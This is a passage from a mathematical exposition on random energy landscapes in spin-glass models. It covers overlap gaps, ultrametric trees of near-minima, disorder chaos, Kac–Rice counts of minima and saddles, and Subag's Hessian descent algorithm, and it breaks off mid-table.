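At 95%, no two points have an overlap between about 0.52 and 0.92. With d = 1,000, the expected number of pairs at overlap 0.6 is at most e^(−50). This missing range is an overlap gap. In the definition Gamarnik and colleagues use, a landscape has an overlap gap if there are numbers 0 < ν₁ < ν₂ < 1 such that every two near-minima have an overlap in [0, ν₁] or [ν₂, 1]. The gap describes where low points lie relative to each other, and it matters for optimisation because it blocks many algorithms.

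At 90% of the maximum depth, s is positive at every overlap, so the pair count no longer shows a gap. This doesn't prove that pairs exist at every overlap, only that this argument can't exclude them. The same landscape can thus have an overlap gap for one meaning of "near" and not for another. As p grows, the pair count shows a gap at shallower depths, down to 1/√2 ≈ 71% of the maximum.

Sets of more than two points can have a gap in their possible overlaps at energies where pairs have none. Gamarnik and colleagues considered m points whose mutual overlaps are all about the same. For large enough p, some values of the common overlap are impossible once all the points are deeper than a fraction 1/√m of the maximum depth. For m = 100, this happens at just over 10% of the maximum depth.

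Mathematicians have proved that the pure p-spin model on the cube has a gap in the overlaps between pairs of near-minima for even p ≥ 4, not just for very large p. The SK model (p = 2) has no such gap because its α is continuous.

### The tree of near-minima

When α has several steps, groups contain subgroups, and when α is continuous, this nesting has infinitely many levels. Parisi found this structure through the replica trick. As Chatterjee describes it, Parisi divided the n copies of the system into blocks and the blocks into sub-blocks, and gave the highest overlap to copies in the same smallest block.

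For example, take 12 copies in blocks of m₁ = 6, each with sub-blocks of m₂ = 3. Each copy has 11 partners, with 2 in its sub-block, 3 elsewhere in its block, and 6 outside. The fraction of partners at the lowest overlap is 6/11, or (n − m₁)/(n − 1) in general. The trick requires setting n = 0, which turns this fraction into m₁, and Parisi takes m₁ to be between 0 and 1. In the same way, the fraction with at most the middle overlap becomes m₂. So the block sizes are the probabilities in the overlap distribution.

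David Ruelle turned these calculations into an actual random object, a probability cascade:

1. Start from a root with infinitely many branches. Give them random weights u from a Poisson process whose density is proportional to u^(−1−m₁).
2. Split every branch in the same way using m₂, and continue for as many levels as α has steps.
3. Multiply the weights along each path to get the weight of the leaf at its end, then rescale so that the total is 1. Each leaf stands for one group of near-minima.
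4. Let the overlap of two leaves depend only on the level at which their paths separate.

If we multiply the weights at one branching point by independent copies of a positive random factor X, the resulting collection has the same distribution as if we had multiplied every weight by the constant (E[X^m])^(1/m). We can therefore average out the tree one level at a time, using an average with its own exponent m at each level. These are the nested averages in Guerra's interpolation.

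When near-minima are organized in a tree, the two smallest of the three overlaps among any three of them are equal. If points 1 and 2 have overlap 0.9 and points 2 and 3 have overlap 0.5, then points 1 and 3 must also have overlap 0.5. In terms of distances, every triangle is isosceles, and its two equal sides are at least as long as the third. Mathematicians call such a set ultrametric.

Physicists proposed ultrametricity in the 1980s, and Dmitry Panchenko proved it in the 2010s. He started from identities that Stefano Ghirlanda and Francesco Guerra had found in the late 1990s. Under these identities, if we draw n points at a low temperature and then one more, the overlap of the new point with point 1 is a fresh draw from the overlap distribution with probability 1/n. With probability 1/n each, it equals one of the overlaps that point 1 already has with points 2 to n. Panchenko proved that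 any overlaps satisfying these identities are ultrametric. Subag explains that when this is combined with an earlier result of Francesco Baffioni and Francesco Rosati, the distribution of a single overlap, and hence α, determines the joint distribution of all of them, which is given by Ruelle's cascade.

The theorem concerns random draws as d goes to infinity, so a small share of triples may break the rule in any finite landscape. It also requires the identities, which hold for mixtures with enough degrees. For them to hold in the SK model, one first has to add a perturbation too small to affect the energy per parameter.

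On the sphere, the branching points of the tree correspond to points inside the ball. Subag looks for points m in the ball, with squared length q, that satisfy two conditions. The thin band of points x with ⟨x, m⟩ ≈ q must have a probability that is not exponentially small, and many independent draws from the band must have mutual overlaps of about q with a probability that is not exponentially small. Such an m must be close to the lowest point of H on the smaller sphere of radius √q. The proof relies on using many draws, because averaging over many nearly orthogonal points reduces the random fluctuations so much that one estimate holds for every m in the ball at once.

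### Why a stable minimum value means an unstable minimiser

We can also show that a landscape has many distant near-minima without solving for α, by measuring how much min H varies between draws. To see why this variation matters, suppose each corner s of the cube has energy −Σ g_i s_i, with independent Gaussian g_i. Chatterjee's *Disorder chaos and multiple valleys in spin glasses* (2009) uses this example to show that near-minima need not be far apart even if the energies at almost all pairs of corners are nearly independent. The minimiser has s_i = sign(g_i), and every corner within 1% of the lowest energy has an overlap of at least about 0.84 with it. The minimum is −Σ|g_i|, and its variance is 0.36·d, the same order as the variance of the energy at one fixed corner.

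If the variance of the minimum is much smaller than that, Chatterjee calls the landscape superconcentrated. His argument in *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (2008) then produces distant near-minima in four steps:

1. Mix the landscape with an independent copy H′ by setting H_t = e^(−t)·H + √(1 − e^(−2t))·H′. This has the same distribution as H and correlation e^(−t) with it. Let x₀ and x_t be the minimisers of H and H_t.
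2. Integration by parts gives an exact identity: Var(min H) = d·∫₀^∞ e^(−t)·E[ξ(⟨x₀, x_t⟩)] dt.
3. The expectation in the integral is never negative and never increases with t. Writing v for Var(min H)/d, we get E[ξ(⟨x₀, x_t⟩)] ≤ v/(1 − e^(−t)).
4. The landscape H equals e^(−t)·H_t plus √(1 − e^(−2t)) times a landscape W that is independent of H_t. Since x_t depends only on H_t, the value W(x_t) is an ordinary one, of order √d. Therefore H(x_t) is close to e^(−t) times the lowest value of H_t, and x_t is a near-minimum of the original landscape.

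Suppose v is 0.0001 in an SK landscape, where ξ(q) = q²/2, and take t = 0.01. The two landscapes have correlation 0.99, yet by step 3 the root-mean-square overlap of their minimisers is at most 0.14. By step 4, the new minimiser's energy in the old landscape is only about 1% above the ground-state energy. This small change in the randomness turns the minimiser through almost a right angle, which physicists call disorder chaos. Repeating the perturbation gives more near-minima, almost all nearly orthogonal to one another. Chaos also implies superconcentration, so the two properties are equivalent.

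We still have to prove that v tends to zero, and how fast it does so determines how many points we get. For the SK model, Chatterjee bounded the variance of the free energy at any fixed temperature by a constant times d/log d, and obtained (log d)^(1/8) nearly orthogonal near-minima. This number is less than 2 even for d = 10²³, so the theorem mattered as a proof of principle.

Ding, Eldan and Zhai's *On multiple peaks and moderate deviations for supremum of Gaussian field* (2013) improved the count to exp(c/v), where the constant c depends on the tolerances. With the same kind of variance bound, this is a power of d. Their proof does not need Chatterjee's assumption that no two points have negatively correlated energies. They showed that exp(c/v) has the right form for Gaussian functions in general, using an example with about e^(1/v) independent Gaussian values, each duplicated many times.

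Chen, Handschy and Lerman (2016), in *On the energy landscape of the mixed even p-spin model*, proved that there are exponentially many near-minima by working directly with the minimisers on the cube. They showed that the lowest combined energy of two points, one in each of two slightly different landscapes, rises by an amount proportional to d if the points must have an overlap above ε in absolute value. The probability that the two minimisers overlap this much is therefore exponentially small. We can then perturb the landscape exponentially many times before we expect any two of the minimisers to overlap this much.

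| Result | Landscape on the cube | Number of nearly orthogonal near-minima |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee, 2009 | SK | (log d)^(1/8) |
| Ding and colleagues, 2013 | SK | d^c |
| Chen and colleagues, 2016 | All mixed models of even degrees | e^(cd) |

The last result holds when the energy tolerance and ε stay fixed as d grows. Chen and colleagues also found exponentially many equally spaced points at every energy level between zero and the minimum.

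None of these theorems shows that the near-minima lie in separate valleys. Chatterjee wrote of multiple valleys only "in a weak sense", because an isolated low point need not represent a valley. The pure 2-spin model on the sphere is an example. It has exponentially many nearly orthogonal near-minima, since every unit vector in the span of the lowest 1% of eigenvectors has nearly the lowest energy. But we can move between any two of these vectors while keeping the energy nearly minimal, and the landscape has only two local minima, the lowest eigenvector and its negative.

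### Flat directions near the bottom

Whether near-minima lie in separate valleys depends on the curvature around them. Sellke (2024), in *On Marginal Stability in Low Temperature Spherical Spin Glasses*, showed that Parisi's formula determines this too. Let c = L − A(1), using the optimal L and α. At every point close enough to the ground state, almost all the eigenvalues of the Hessian of H/d fill an interval with endpoints

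c·(√ξ″(1) − 1/c)² and c·(√ξ″(1) + 1/c)².

The lower endpoint is zero exactly when c = 1/√ξ″(1). Many directions are then almost flat, and physicists call the point marginally stable. The condition holds whenever α is strictly increasing up to overlap 1.

| Landscape | Lower end of the interval | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Pure 2-spin | 0 | 5.66 |
| q² + q⁴/12 | 0 | 6.93 |
| Pure 3-spin | 0.07 | 9.87 |
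| Pure 4-spin | 0.25 | 14.1 |

The pure 2-spin model has flat directions, but its α is zero and it has no tree. *Probing marginal stability in the spherical p=2 model* (2024) describes its low-temperature phase as a trivial spin glass. Flat directions alone are therefore not evidence of a tree. The 3-spin model is not flat, but its softest directions are about 70 times softer than average, so they could easily be mistaken for flat ones during optimisation.

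A few eigenvalues might still lie outside the interval, and even one near zero could connect two groups. Sellke ruled this out for landscapes with only even degrees. Earlier work had already done so for pure models such as the 3-spin by counting stationary points.

For even landscapes without flat directions, Sellke proved that if δ is small, every connected piece of the set of points with energy per parameter within δ of the lowest contains exactly one stationary point, a local minimum. Each piece has a diameter of at most a constant times √δ, and different pieces are separated by at least a constant distance that doesn't depend on δ. Sellke's proof works by following the gradient downhill from any point in the set. The path must end at a stationary point that is still in the set, and the curvature there makes it a minimum with a small bowl around it.

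Sellke notes that if α instead increases strictly on the whole interval from q to 1, then for any δ > 0 there are pairs of points with overlap q whose energies are both within δ of the minimum.

The absence of flat directions also makes the landscape sensitive to small changes in the randomness. Sellke proved, for even landscapes with enough degrees, that replacing a share of order 1/d of the variance moves the low-temperature distribution by a distance that does not shrink as d grows. The pure models suggest that this happens because the replacement changes the energy of each minimum by a random amount of order 1. The gaps between the lowest minima are also of order 1, so their ranking changes.

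### Testing a landscape by its overlaps

We can look for these structures numerically in a landscape whose α we don't know. We run an optimiser or a low-temperature simulation from many independent random starting points, keep the final points whose energy is below a chosen threshold, and compute the overlap of every pair (19,900 pairs for 200 points). We then plot a histogram of the overlaps and repeat for several thresholds, values of d and draws of the landscape.

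If the distribution of overlaps has one peak near 0 and another near 1, and the gap between them empties as d grows, that is evidence that the near-minima form separate groups. If the gap stays filled, they may form a tree. In a tree, the two smallest overlaps in each triple of near-minima should be close, which we can check. Even for unrelated points, the peak at 0 has a width of about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000, so smaller differences in overlap mean little.

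Symmetries add spurious copies of near-minima. For an even landscape, every near-minimum x comes with −x, so the histogram is symmetric about zero overlap. Talagrand's lumps also come in symmetric pairs when p is even, according to *The spin-glass phase-transition in the Hopfield model with p-spin interactions*. Chen and colleagues therefore use the absolute value of the overlap. In a neural network layer with 100 hidden neurons, reordering the neurons gives 100! copies of every solution, so we need to match the neurons of two networks before comparing their weights.

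A histogram of overlaps with a single peak at 0 can look like an absence of structure even when there are many clusters. Gamarnik and colleagues studied the pure p-spin model on the cube at temperatures between 0.85 and 1.20, just above the point where replica symmetry breaking begins. They proved that, for large p, the probability is spread over exponentially many well-separated clusters, each with an exponentially small share. Two independent draws almost never land in the same cluster, so their overlap is almost always near 0 and the histogram doesn't show the clusters. Independent optimiser runs can miss clusters at lower energies in the same way, if each run ends in a different one.

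One way to measure how far apart near-minima are is to fix a near-minimum x and, for each overlap q between 0 and 1, search for the lowest energy among points that have overlap q with x. If this energy rises above the threshold at intermediate q and falls again as q approaches 0, x is in a separate group. If it stays below the threshold throughout, there are near-minima at every distance from x. The search gives only upper bounds on the lowest energies, so an apparent barrier may just mean that the optimiser failed, and low values are more reliable evidence than high ones.

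## Counting minima and saddles at each energy

Overlaps describe how near-minima are arranged, but not how many separate minima there are or how high the saddles between them lie. For Gaussian landscapes, the Kac–Rice formula gives the average number of stationary points at each energy and can count minima and saddles separately.

### The Kac–Rice formula

The Kac–Rice formula, used to count minima and saddles, grew out of work on the zeros of random functions. In 1943 Marc Kac calculated the average number of real roots of a polynomial with independent Gaussian coefficients, as Pacco (2025) recounts in *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes*. For degree 1,000 the average is about 5. Stephen Rice studied the zeros of random Gaussian functions in the same way.

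To count the zeros of a function f on an interval, we could pick points x at random and check how often f(x) falls in a narrow window of width w around zero. Near a zero where f has slope 2, f stays in the window over a length w/2. Near a zero with slope 10, it does so over only w/10. Random points therefore hit steep zeros less often, and multiplying each hit by the slope |f′(x)| corrects for this. Averaging over the random function gives

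average number of zeros = ∫ φ_x(0) · E[ |f′(x)| given f(x) = 0 ] dx,

where φ_x(0) is the probability density of f(x) at zero.

To count stationary points, we put the gradient in the place of f, the Hessian in the place of f′, and the absolute value of the Hessian's determinant in the place of the slope:

average number of stationary points = ∫ φ_x(0) · E[ |det ∇²F(x)| given ∇F(x) = 0 ] dx.

The integral runs over the sphere, and φ_x is now the density of the gradient. To count the stationary points with a given energy or index, we include only the draws in which F has that energy or index at x.

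### The pure p-spin model step by step

Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, carried out this calculation rigorously for the pure p-spin model. Because the landscape is isotropic, every x contributes equally, and the integral is the area of the sphere times the value at one point. Suppose we want stationary points at depth E, where H(x) = −E·d and so F(x) = −E√d. Four factors matter:

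1. **Area.** The unit sphere in d dimensions has area 2π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2), which is about (2πe/d)^(d/2) for large d.
2. **Zero gradient.** Two points an angle t apart have overlap cos t, so the variance of the difference in F between them is 2(1 − cos^p t) ≈ p·t². Each of the d − 1 components of the gradient therefore has variance p. The components are independent, and their joint density at zero is (2πp)^(−(d−1)/2).
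3. **Energy.** The density of F(x) at −E√d is proportional to exp(−dE²/2).
4. **Determinant.** If F(x) = −E√d, the average value of F at angle t from x is −E√d·cos^p t, which is about −E√d·(1 − pt²/2). The landscape thus curves upwards by pE√d on average in every direction. Around this average, the Hessian fluctuates like a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian entries, with variance p(p − 1) off the diagonal and twice that on it.

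The Hessian is therefore a random symmetric matrix shifted in proportion to the depth. The eigenvalues of the random part fill the interval from −2√(p(p−1)d) to 2√(p(p−1)d) with a semicircular density. After dividing by √d, the eigenvalues of the whole Hessian lie between pE − 2√(p(p−1)) and pE + 2√(p(p−1)).

The factors can be multiplied for two reasons. First, the gradient at a point is independent of the energy and Hessian there, so requiring the gradient to be zero does not change the determinant. Second, the eigenvalues depart from the semicircle only with probability about exp(−c·d²), for some constant c. This is too rare to affect a quantity that grows only exponentially in d, so the logarithm of the determinant is the sum of log|λ| over a shifted semicircle.

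The powers of d cancel in the product, and the average number of stationary points near depth E is e^(dΣ(E)) to leading order, with complexity

Σ(E) = ½·log(p − 1) − (p − 2)E²/(4(p − 1)) − I(E).

Here I(E) is zero up to the depth

E∞ = 2√((p − 1)/p),

and beyond it

I(E) = (E/E∞²)·√(E² − E∞²) − log[(E + √(E² − E∞²))/E∞].

At E∞ the shift pE equals the radius 2√(p(p−1)), so the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero. At smaller depths, a positive fraction of the directions at a stationary point lead downhill, while at greater depths the whole bulk of the spectrum is positive and most stationary points are minima. For p = 3, the radius is 4.899 and the shift is 3E, so E∞ = 1.633.

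### The narrow band of minima

For p = 3, the formula becomes Σ(E) = 0.3466 − E²/8 − I(E), which is largest at E = 0. At that energy, a landscape with d = 1,000 has about e^347, or 10^150, stationary points. Nearly all of them are saddles with about half their directions downhill.

At E∞ the complexity is 0.3466 − 0.3333 ≈ 0.0132. With d = 1,000, that gives e^13.24, or roughly 560,000 minima. This is an enormous reduction from 10^150. The complexity then falls to zero at the ground state, whose depth is 1.657:

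| Depth E | Complexity of minima | e^(dΣ) for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.633 | 0.0132 | 560,000 |
| 1.640 | 0.0098 | 19,000 |
| 1.650 | 0.0043 | 70 |
| 1.655 | 0.0012 | 3.5 |
| 1.657 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.660 | −0.0019 | 0.15 |

In the last row the complexity is negative, so the average number of points shrinks exponentially with d. At d = 10,000 that average is about 10^(−8).

All the minima lie in a band only 1.5% of the depth wide. Auffinger and colleagues proved that the probability of finding a minimum above the band, or a saddle with any fixed number of downhill directions, is at most about exp(−c·d²). The band is wider for higher degrees:

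| Degree p | Minima take over at | Ground state | Complexity where minima take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.633 | 1.657 | 0.0132 |
| 4 | 1.732 | 1.794 | 0.0493 |
| 10 | 1.897 | 2.135 | 0.299 |

The slope of Σ at the ground state is −0.625 for p = 3. Its size matches α from Parisi's formula, so comparing the two is a useful way to check a calculation.

A comparison with simulations can go wrong if it mixes energy conventions or ignores the prefactor that e^(dΣ) omits. With covariance d·q^p/2, the band for p = 3 runs from 1.155 to 1.172. Auffinger and colleagues calculated that the prefactor shrinks like d^(−1/3) at E∞. For d = 1,000, it reduces the average number of stationary points at or below E∞ from 560,000 to a few tens of thousands.

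### Saddles in layers

Saddles with only a few downhill directions also occur in the band of minima, and they appear in layers. Auffinger and colleagues found an exact identity, valid for every d, that expresses the average number of stationary points of index k through the (k + 1)-th smallest eigenvalue of a d × d random symmetric matrix. An eigenvalue rarely lies outside the semicircle, and having k + 1 of them below its lower edge is rarer still. The complexity of stationary points with index k is therefore

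Σ_k(E) = ½·log(p − 1) − (p − 2)E²/(4(p − 1)) − (k + 1)·I(E), for E ≥ E∞.

Each extra downhill direction costs another I(E). The depth where Σ_k reaches zero is the greatest depth at which stationary points of index k occur. For p = 3:

| Index k | Greatest depth |
|---|---|
| 0 (minima) | 1.657 |
| 1 | 1.653 |
| 2 | 1.650 |
| 10 | 1.643 |
| 100 | 1.636 |

Between depths 1.653 and 1.657, every stationary point is a minimum. A path from the ground state to any other minimum must therefore climb to a depth of 1.653 or less. With a million parameters, the climb is at least 4,100 units of energy, although the second-lowest minimum is typically only one or two units above the ground state.

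The layers are hard to see in small simulations. At depth 1.64, I(E) is 0.00053, so with d = 1,000 there are only about 1.7 times as many minima as saddles of index 1. With d = 10,000, there are about 200 times as many.

### The Bray–Dean relation between energy and index

Above the band, the number of downhill directions is proportional to d, and the energy determines the proportion. Alan Bray and David Dean derived this relation for Gaussian random functions in general, using the independence of the gradient and the Hessian at a point. Because of that independence, the index of a stationary point depends only on how far the semicircle of Hessian eigenvalues has shifted. If r is the shift divided by the semicircle's radius, the fraction of downhill directions is the part of the semicircle below zero:

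index/d = ½ − (1/π)·[arcsin r + r·√(1 − r²)].

In a pure model, r = E/E∞. For p = 3:

| Depth E | r | Fraction of downhill directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.816 | 0.5 | 19.6% |
| 1.470 | 0.9 | 1.9% |
| 1.617 | 0.99 | 0.06% |
| 1.633 | 1 | 0 |

The fraction of downhill directions falls quickly with depth and then flattens out. At depth 1.617, a stationary point in a landscape with a million parameters still has about 600 downhill directions, but a random direction is almost certain to lead uphill. Testing a few dozen random directions would therefore wrongly suggest that the point is a minimum. Computing the smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian avoids this mistake.

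For a mixed model, the average count gives the same curve with r = E/E_th and a different threshold. Writing ξ, ξ′ and ξ″ for the values at overlap 1,

E_th = [ξ·(ξ″ − ξ′) + ξ′²]/(ξ′·√ξ″).

For ξ(q) = ½q² + ½q³, the threshold is 7.75/5 = 1.55. This formula describes the stationary points that are most common in the average count, which is misleading in some mixed models.

### Average and typical counts

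The Kac–Rice formula gives the number of stationary points averaged over all draws of the landscape, which can differ from the number in a typical landscape. If the average number in some range of energies is exponentially small, almost no landscape has a stationary point there, because the probability of having at least one cannot exceed the average. This shows that the depth of the global minimum is at most 1.657 for p = 3. A large average does not show that a typical landscape has many stationary points, because a few exceptional landscapes may account for it.

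Suppose a typical landscape has e^(0.01d) stationary points at a certain energy, but a fraction e^(−0.01d) of landscapes have e^(0.03d). The rare landscapes alone contribute e^(0.02d) to the average count. With d = 1,000, a typical landscape has about 22,000 stationary points and the average is about 490 million, although only about one landscape in 22,000 is one of the rare ones.

Physicists call the logarithm of the average number of stationary points the annealed complexity, and the average of the logarithm of that number the quenched complexity. The quenched complexity gives the typical number. It is never larger than the annealed complexity, because the logarithm is concave. In some mixed models the two differ greatly. Subag (2015) notes in *The complexity of spherical p-spin models* that some landscapes have a range of energies where the average number of stationary points is exponentially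 large but the probability that there are any at all tends to zero.

For the pure models, Subag proved that the average is typical by calculating the average of N², where N is the number of stationary points. N² counts ordered pairs of these points, and the Kac–Rice formula can count pairs too, with one term for each overlap r. Most pairs of points on the sphere are nearly orthogonal, and the landscape is almost independent at two such points, so pairs near r = 0 contribute about the square of the average of N. Pairs of points on the sphere with larger overlaps are exponentially rarer, but a low stationary point makes a second one nearby more likely, so the calculation must show that the rarity outweighs this increase.

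Subag found that the exponent for pairs has its unique maximum at r = 0 for every depth up to √(2(p − 1)·log(p − 1)/(p − 2)). For p = 3 this limit is 1.665, which is deeper than the ground state, so the argument covers every energy that occurs. For the band of minima, a finer calculation shows that the average of N² divided by the square of the average of N tends to 1. If this ratio is 1.0001, then by Chebyshev's inequality N differs from its average by more than 10% in at most 1% of landscapes.

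This also gives a second derivation of the depth 1.657. Auffinger and colleagues needed Parisi's formula to prove that minima exist close to the point where the complexity vanishes. Subag proved this without the formula.

Auffinger and Gold (2020) extended the result to saddles in *The number of saddles of the spherical p-spin model*, proving that the typical and average numbers agree for stationary points of any fixed index in the band. The determinants are harder to handle for saddles because the index constrains individual eigenvalues of two correlated matrices at once. They treated the two sets of eigenvalues as a single random motion observed at two times. Above the band, the exponents also agree, and for p ≥ 32 the ratio of the actual number to the average tends to 1, according to Subag's review.

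### Why mixed models are harder

In a pure model, multiplying x by a factor c multiplies the landscape by c^p. The slope in the radial direction is therefore p times the energy, and this slope sets the shift of the Hessian. In a mixed model, the energy from each part is multiplied by that part's own degree. For example, in a landscape with a quadratic and a cubic part, a point at depth 1.5 may get 1.0 from the quadratic part and 0.5 from the cubic part, which gives a shift of 2 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. Another point at the same depth may get 0.5 and 1.0, which gives a shift of 4 and makes it more likely to be a minimum. Because minima and saddles with many downhill directions can occur at the same energy, we have to count stationary points by energy and shift together.

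The average count can also fail. For ξ(q) = q³ + q¹⁶/16, the formula for E_th predicts that minima start to outnumber saddles at a depth of 1.858, which is below the ground state at 1.821. For ξ(q) = q² + q⁴/16, the corresponding depths are 1.4992 and 1.4982. The lowest point of a smooth function on a sphere must be a minimum, so saddles cannot outnumber minima all the way down to the ground state. Comparing E_th with the ground-state depth from Parisi's formula quickly detects this failure, but passing the test does not prove that the average is typical.

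Kent-Dobias and Kurchan (2022), in *How to count in hierarchical landscapes*, calculated the typical count by applying the replica trick to the number of stationary points. The result depends on the matrix of overlaps between n stationary points in the same landscape and on two other matrices that come from requiring all n gradients to vanish. All three matrices have Parisi's nested block structure. The derivation is not a rigorous proof, but it reproduces the depth from Parisi's formula, as a correct count must.

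If two stationary points drawn at random from the same energy and index are always orthogonal, the overlap matrix has no blocks. If the matrix has blocks, there is a positive probability that the two points have a nonzero overlap, and the stationary points lie in a few large regions, each containing exponentially many of them.

| Landscape | Where minima become the most numerous | Ground state |
|---|---|---|
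| q³ | 1.633 | 1.657 |
| q³ + q¹⁶/16 | 1.82091 | 1.82095 |
| q² + q⁴/16 | only at the ground state itself | 1.4982 |

Adding a small term of degree 16 to the cubic landscape narrows the energy band where minima outnumber saddles from 0.024 to 0.00004. In the last landscape, where α increases continuously, saddles outnumber minima at every energy above the ground state. Kent-Dobias and Kurchan found that saddles with many downhill directions show the nested blocks at energies where the minima do not. A sample of such saddles might therefore show a hierarchy that is absent from a sample of minima at the same energy.

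Mathematicians have proved parts of this picture. Subag describes a result of Brice Huang and Mark Sellke for landscapes with one-step replica symmetry breaking. They counted the points whose energy and radial slope match those of the ground state, and showed that the average count has complexity zero and that the actual count is close to the average. This determines the depth of the ground state, and they used it as one ingredient in a new proof of the lower bound in Parisi's formula. David Belius and Marius Schmidt showed that for any mixture, the average and typical counts agree to leading order if one counts only points whose radial slope is steep enough.

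### Newer methods

The typical count is difficult to calculate because the gradient at one stationary point is correlated with the Hessian at another, and the independence that simplifies the average count holds only at a single point. Ros explains that the calculation is still possible because, for large d, the average of the product of the n Hessian determinants factorises into a product of averages, and the rest depends only on the overlaps between the points.

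The absolute value of the determinant is a separate obstacle because it is hard to average directly. Dropping the absolute value simplifies the calculation, but then each stationary point counts as +1 if its index is even and −1 if it is odd. The total is the Euler characteristic of the sphere, which does not depend on the landscape. For example, the pure 2-spin model with d = 3 has six stationary points, two each of index 0, 1 and 2, so the signed sum is 2 − 2 + 2 = 2. With d = 4 there are eight, and the signed sum is 2 − 2 + 2 − 2 = 0.

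Dropping the absolute value does no harm where nearly all the stationary points are minima, because every sign is then the same. For saddles, earlier authors had to find the distribution of the Hessian separately for each model. Kent-Dobias (2026), in *Stationary point complexity via minimal supersymmetry breaking*, gives a general method that keeps the absolute value. It starts from an identity that Yan Fyodorov had used:

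|det A| = lim (det A)² / [√det(A + iε)·√det(A − iε)] as ε → 0.

Each determinant on the right can be written as an integral over extra variables, which makes averaging easier but leaves 16 unknown quantities even after discarding those that must vanish. Kent-Dobias arranged the variables so that the problem's symmetry reduces these to five. One of them is the density of Hessian eigenvalues at zero, which the signed count does not capture. This density is positive for typical saddles and zero for minima with a gap. Kent-Dobias tested the method on spherical spin glasses, applied it to models including the SK model and sums of squares, and showed how to extend it to typical counts.

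Pacco extended the counts from single minima to triples of minima in the pure p-spin model. Counting triples with fixed energies and mutual overlaps shows whether minima cluster around a given one, which is relevant to how a system that escapes from one minimum moves to others.

### Removing stationary points with a field or a confining term

Adding a random linear function to a random landscape on the sphere can remove almost all its stationary points. Physicists call this function an external field, and it adds a term b·q to the covariance function ξ(q). The complexity of the average number of stationary points, counted over all energies, is ½·log(ξ″(1)/ξ′(1)) when ξ″(1) is larger than ξ′(1), and zero otherwise.

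For ξ(q) = bq + q³, we have ξ′(1) = b + 3 and ξ″(1) = 6:

| Strength b of the field | Complexity of all stationary points | e^(dΣ) for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.347 | 10^150 |
| 1 | 0.203 | 10^88 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 10^40 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

Above b = 3, the average number of critical points for large d is two, one minimum and one maximum. The comparison bound on the depth is exact under the same condition, ξ′(1) ≥ ξ″(1).

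A confining term has the same effect on a landscape defined on the whole of space instead of a sphere. Fyodorov and Le Doussal (2018) studied the function

H(u) = (μ/2)·|u|² + V(u),

where V is a Gaussian function whose covariance at u and v is d·B(|u − v|²/(2d)). Without V, the only stationary point is the bottom of the parabola. The Kac–Rice formula gives the average number of stationary points as the average of |det(∇²V + μ)| divided by μ^d. For large d this stays of order 1 as long as μ exceeds μ_c = √B″(0). Below μ_c, the complexity is

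log(μ_c/μ) − ½·(1 − μ²/μ_c²).

The complexity grows slowly at first as μ falls below μ_c. When μ is 90% of μ_c, it is only 0.010, but for d = 1,000 that already gives about 30,000 stationary points on average. When μ is 50% of μ_c, it is 0.318, and the average number is about 10^138.

A landscape with a single minimum can still be nearly flat at that minimum. Fyodorov and Le Doussal showed that the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian there is (μ − μ_c)²/μ for μ above μ_c. For B(q) = e^(−q), where μ_c = 1, this eigenvalue is 0.5 at μ = 2 and only 0.009 at μ = 1.1. If the correlations of V decay quickly, the smallest eigenvalue at the global minimum becomes positive again just below μ_c, but it grows only as (μ_c − μ)⁴. If V has long-range correlations, it stays at zero for every μ below μ_c.

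### A count does not predict what a search finds

An optimiser does not necessarily end at the most numerous kind of stationary point. The count weights every stationary point equally, whereas the chance that a search reaches a given minimum is proportional to the number of starting points that lead to it. More searches may end in one minimum with a wide basin than in a million with narrow ones. A downhill search also passes saddles without stopping at them for good, so it can end in a minimum even at an energy where saddles exponentially outnumber minima.

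The mistake is easy to make in the pure models, where the lowest energy that the best known efficient algorithms reach is also the energy at which minima become the most numerous stationary points, a depth of 1.633 for p = 3. In mixed models the two energies differ. For ξ(q) = q³ + q¹⁶/16, Kent-Dobias and Kurchan compare a depth of 1.803 for the algorithms with 1.82091 for the energy at which minima become the most numerous. The algorithms stop at an energy where typical stationary points are saddles, and the complexity there does not explain why they stop.

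The points of interest may also be rare. Ros considers a landscape made by adding a hidden vector v, the signal, to random noise of degree 3. When the signal is more than about 2.56 times as strong as the noise, in Ros's units, the ground state has a large overlap with v, so finding it would reveal the signal. But the vast majority of stationary points are still orthogonal to v, and their numbers and curvatures are the same as if there were no signal.

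## Predicting the energy that algorithms reach

We cannot predict where an algorithm stops by counting stationary points, so we have to follow it step by step. This calculation is short for one algorithm.

### Hessian descent

Subag (2018), in *Following the Ground-States of Full-RSB Spherical Spin Glasses*, starts the search at the centre of the sphere. The polynomial that defines H also has values inside the ball, with H = 0 at the centre. The algorithm, called Hessian descent, takes k steps:

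1. At the current point x, compute the gradient and the Hessian of H in the directions orthogonal to x.
2. Find a unit vector v among these directions along which the curvature is close to its most negative value.
3. If the energy initially rises along v, replace v with −v.
4. Move to x + v/√k.

Because v is orthogonal to x, each step adds 1/k to the squared length of x, so the path reaches the sphere after k steps.

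At a point with squared length t, the Hessian in these directions is a symmetric Gaussian matrix whose lowest eigenvalues are close to −2d√ξ″(t). A step of squared length 1/k changes the energy by half the curvature times 1/k, which is −d√ξ″(t)/k. The gradient term can only lower the energy further. Adding up the steps gives

depth reached = ∫₀¹ √ξ″(t) dt.

The neglected third-order terms add an error of at most a constant times 1/√k.

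Because x depends on the landscape, the Hessian at x cannot be treated as a fresh random matrix. Subag nevertheless proved that, with high probability, a positive fraction of the eigenvalues lies close to −2d√ξ″(t) at every point of the ball simultaneously. The chance of failure at one point is about e^(−cd²), which is far smaller than one over the number of points needed to cover the ball. Because so many directions are suitable, the algorithm can find one by multiplying a random vector by a shifted Hessian a fixed number of times. For a landscape of degree p, the running time is proportional to d^p, the number of coefficients.

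In the pure 3-spin model, ξ″(t) = 6t, and the integral of √(6t) from 0 to 1 is (2/3)·√6 ≈ 1.633. This is 98.6% of the global minimum's depth of 1.657 per parameter. With a million parameters, the remaining gap is about 24,000 units of energy.

For a pure model of degree p, the integral is 2√((p − 1)/p), which never exceeds 2:

| Degree p | Depth reached | True depth | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
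| 3 | 1.633 | 1.657 | 98.6% |
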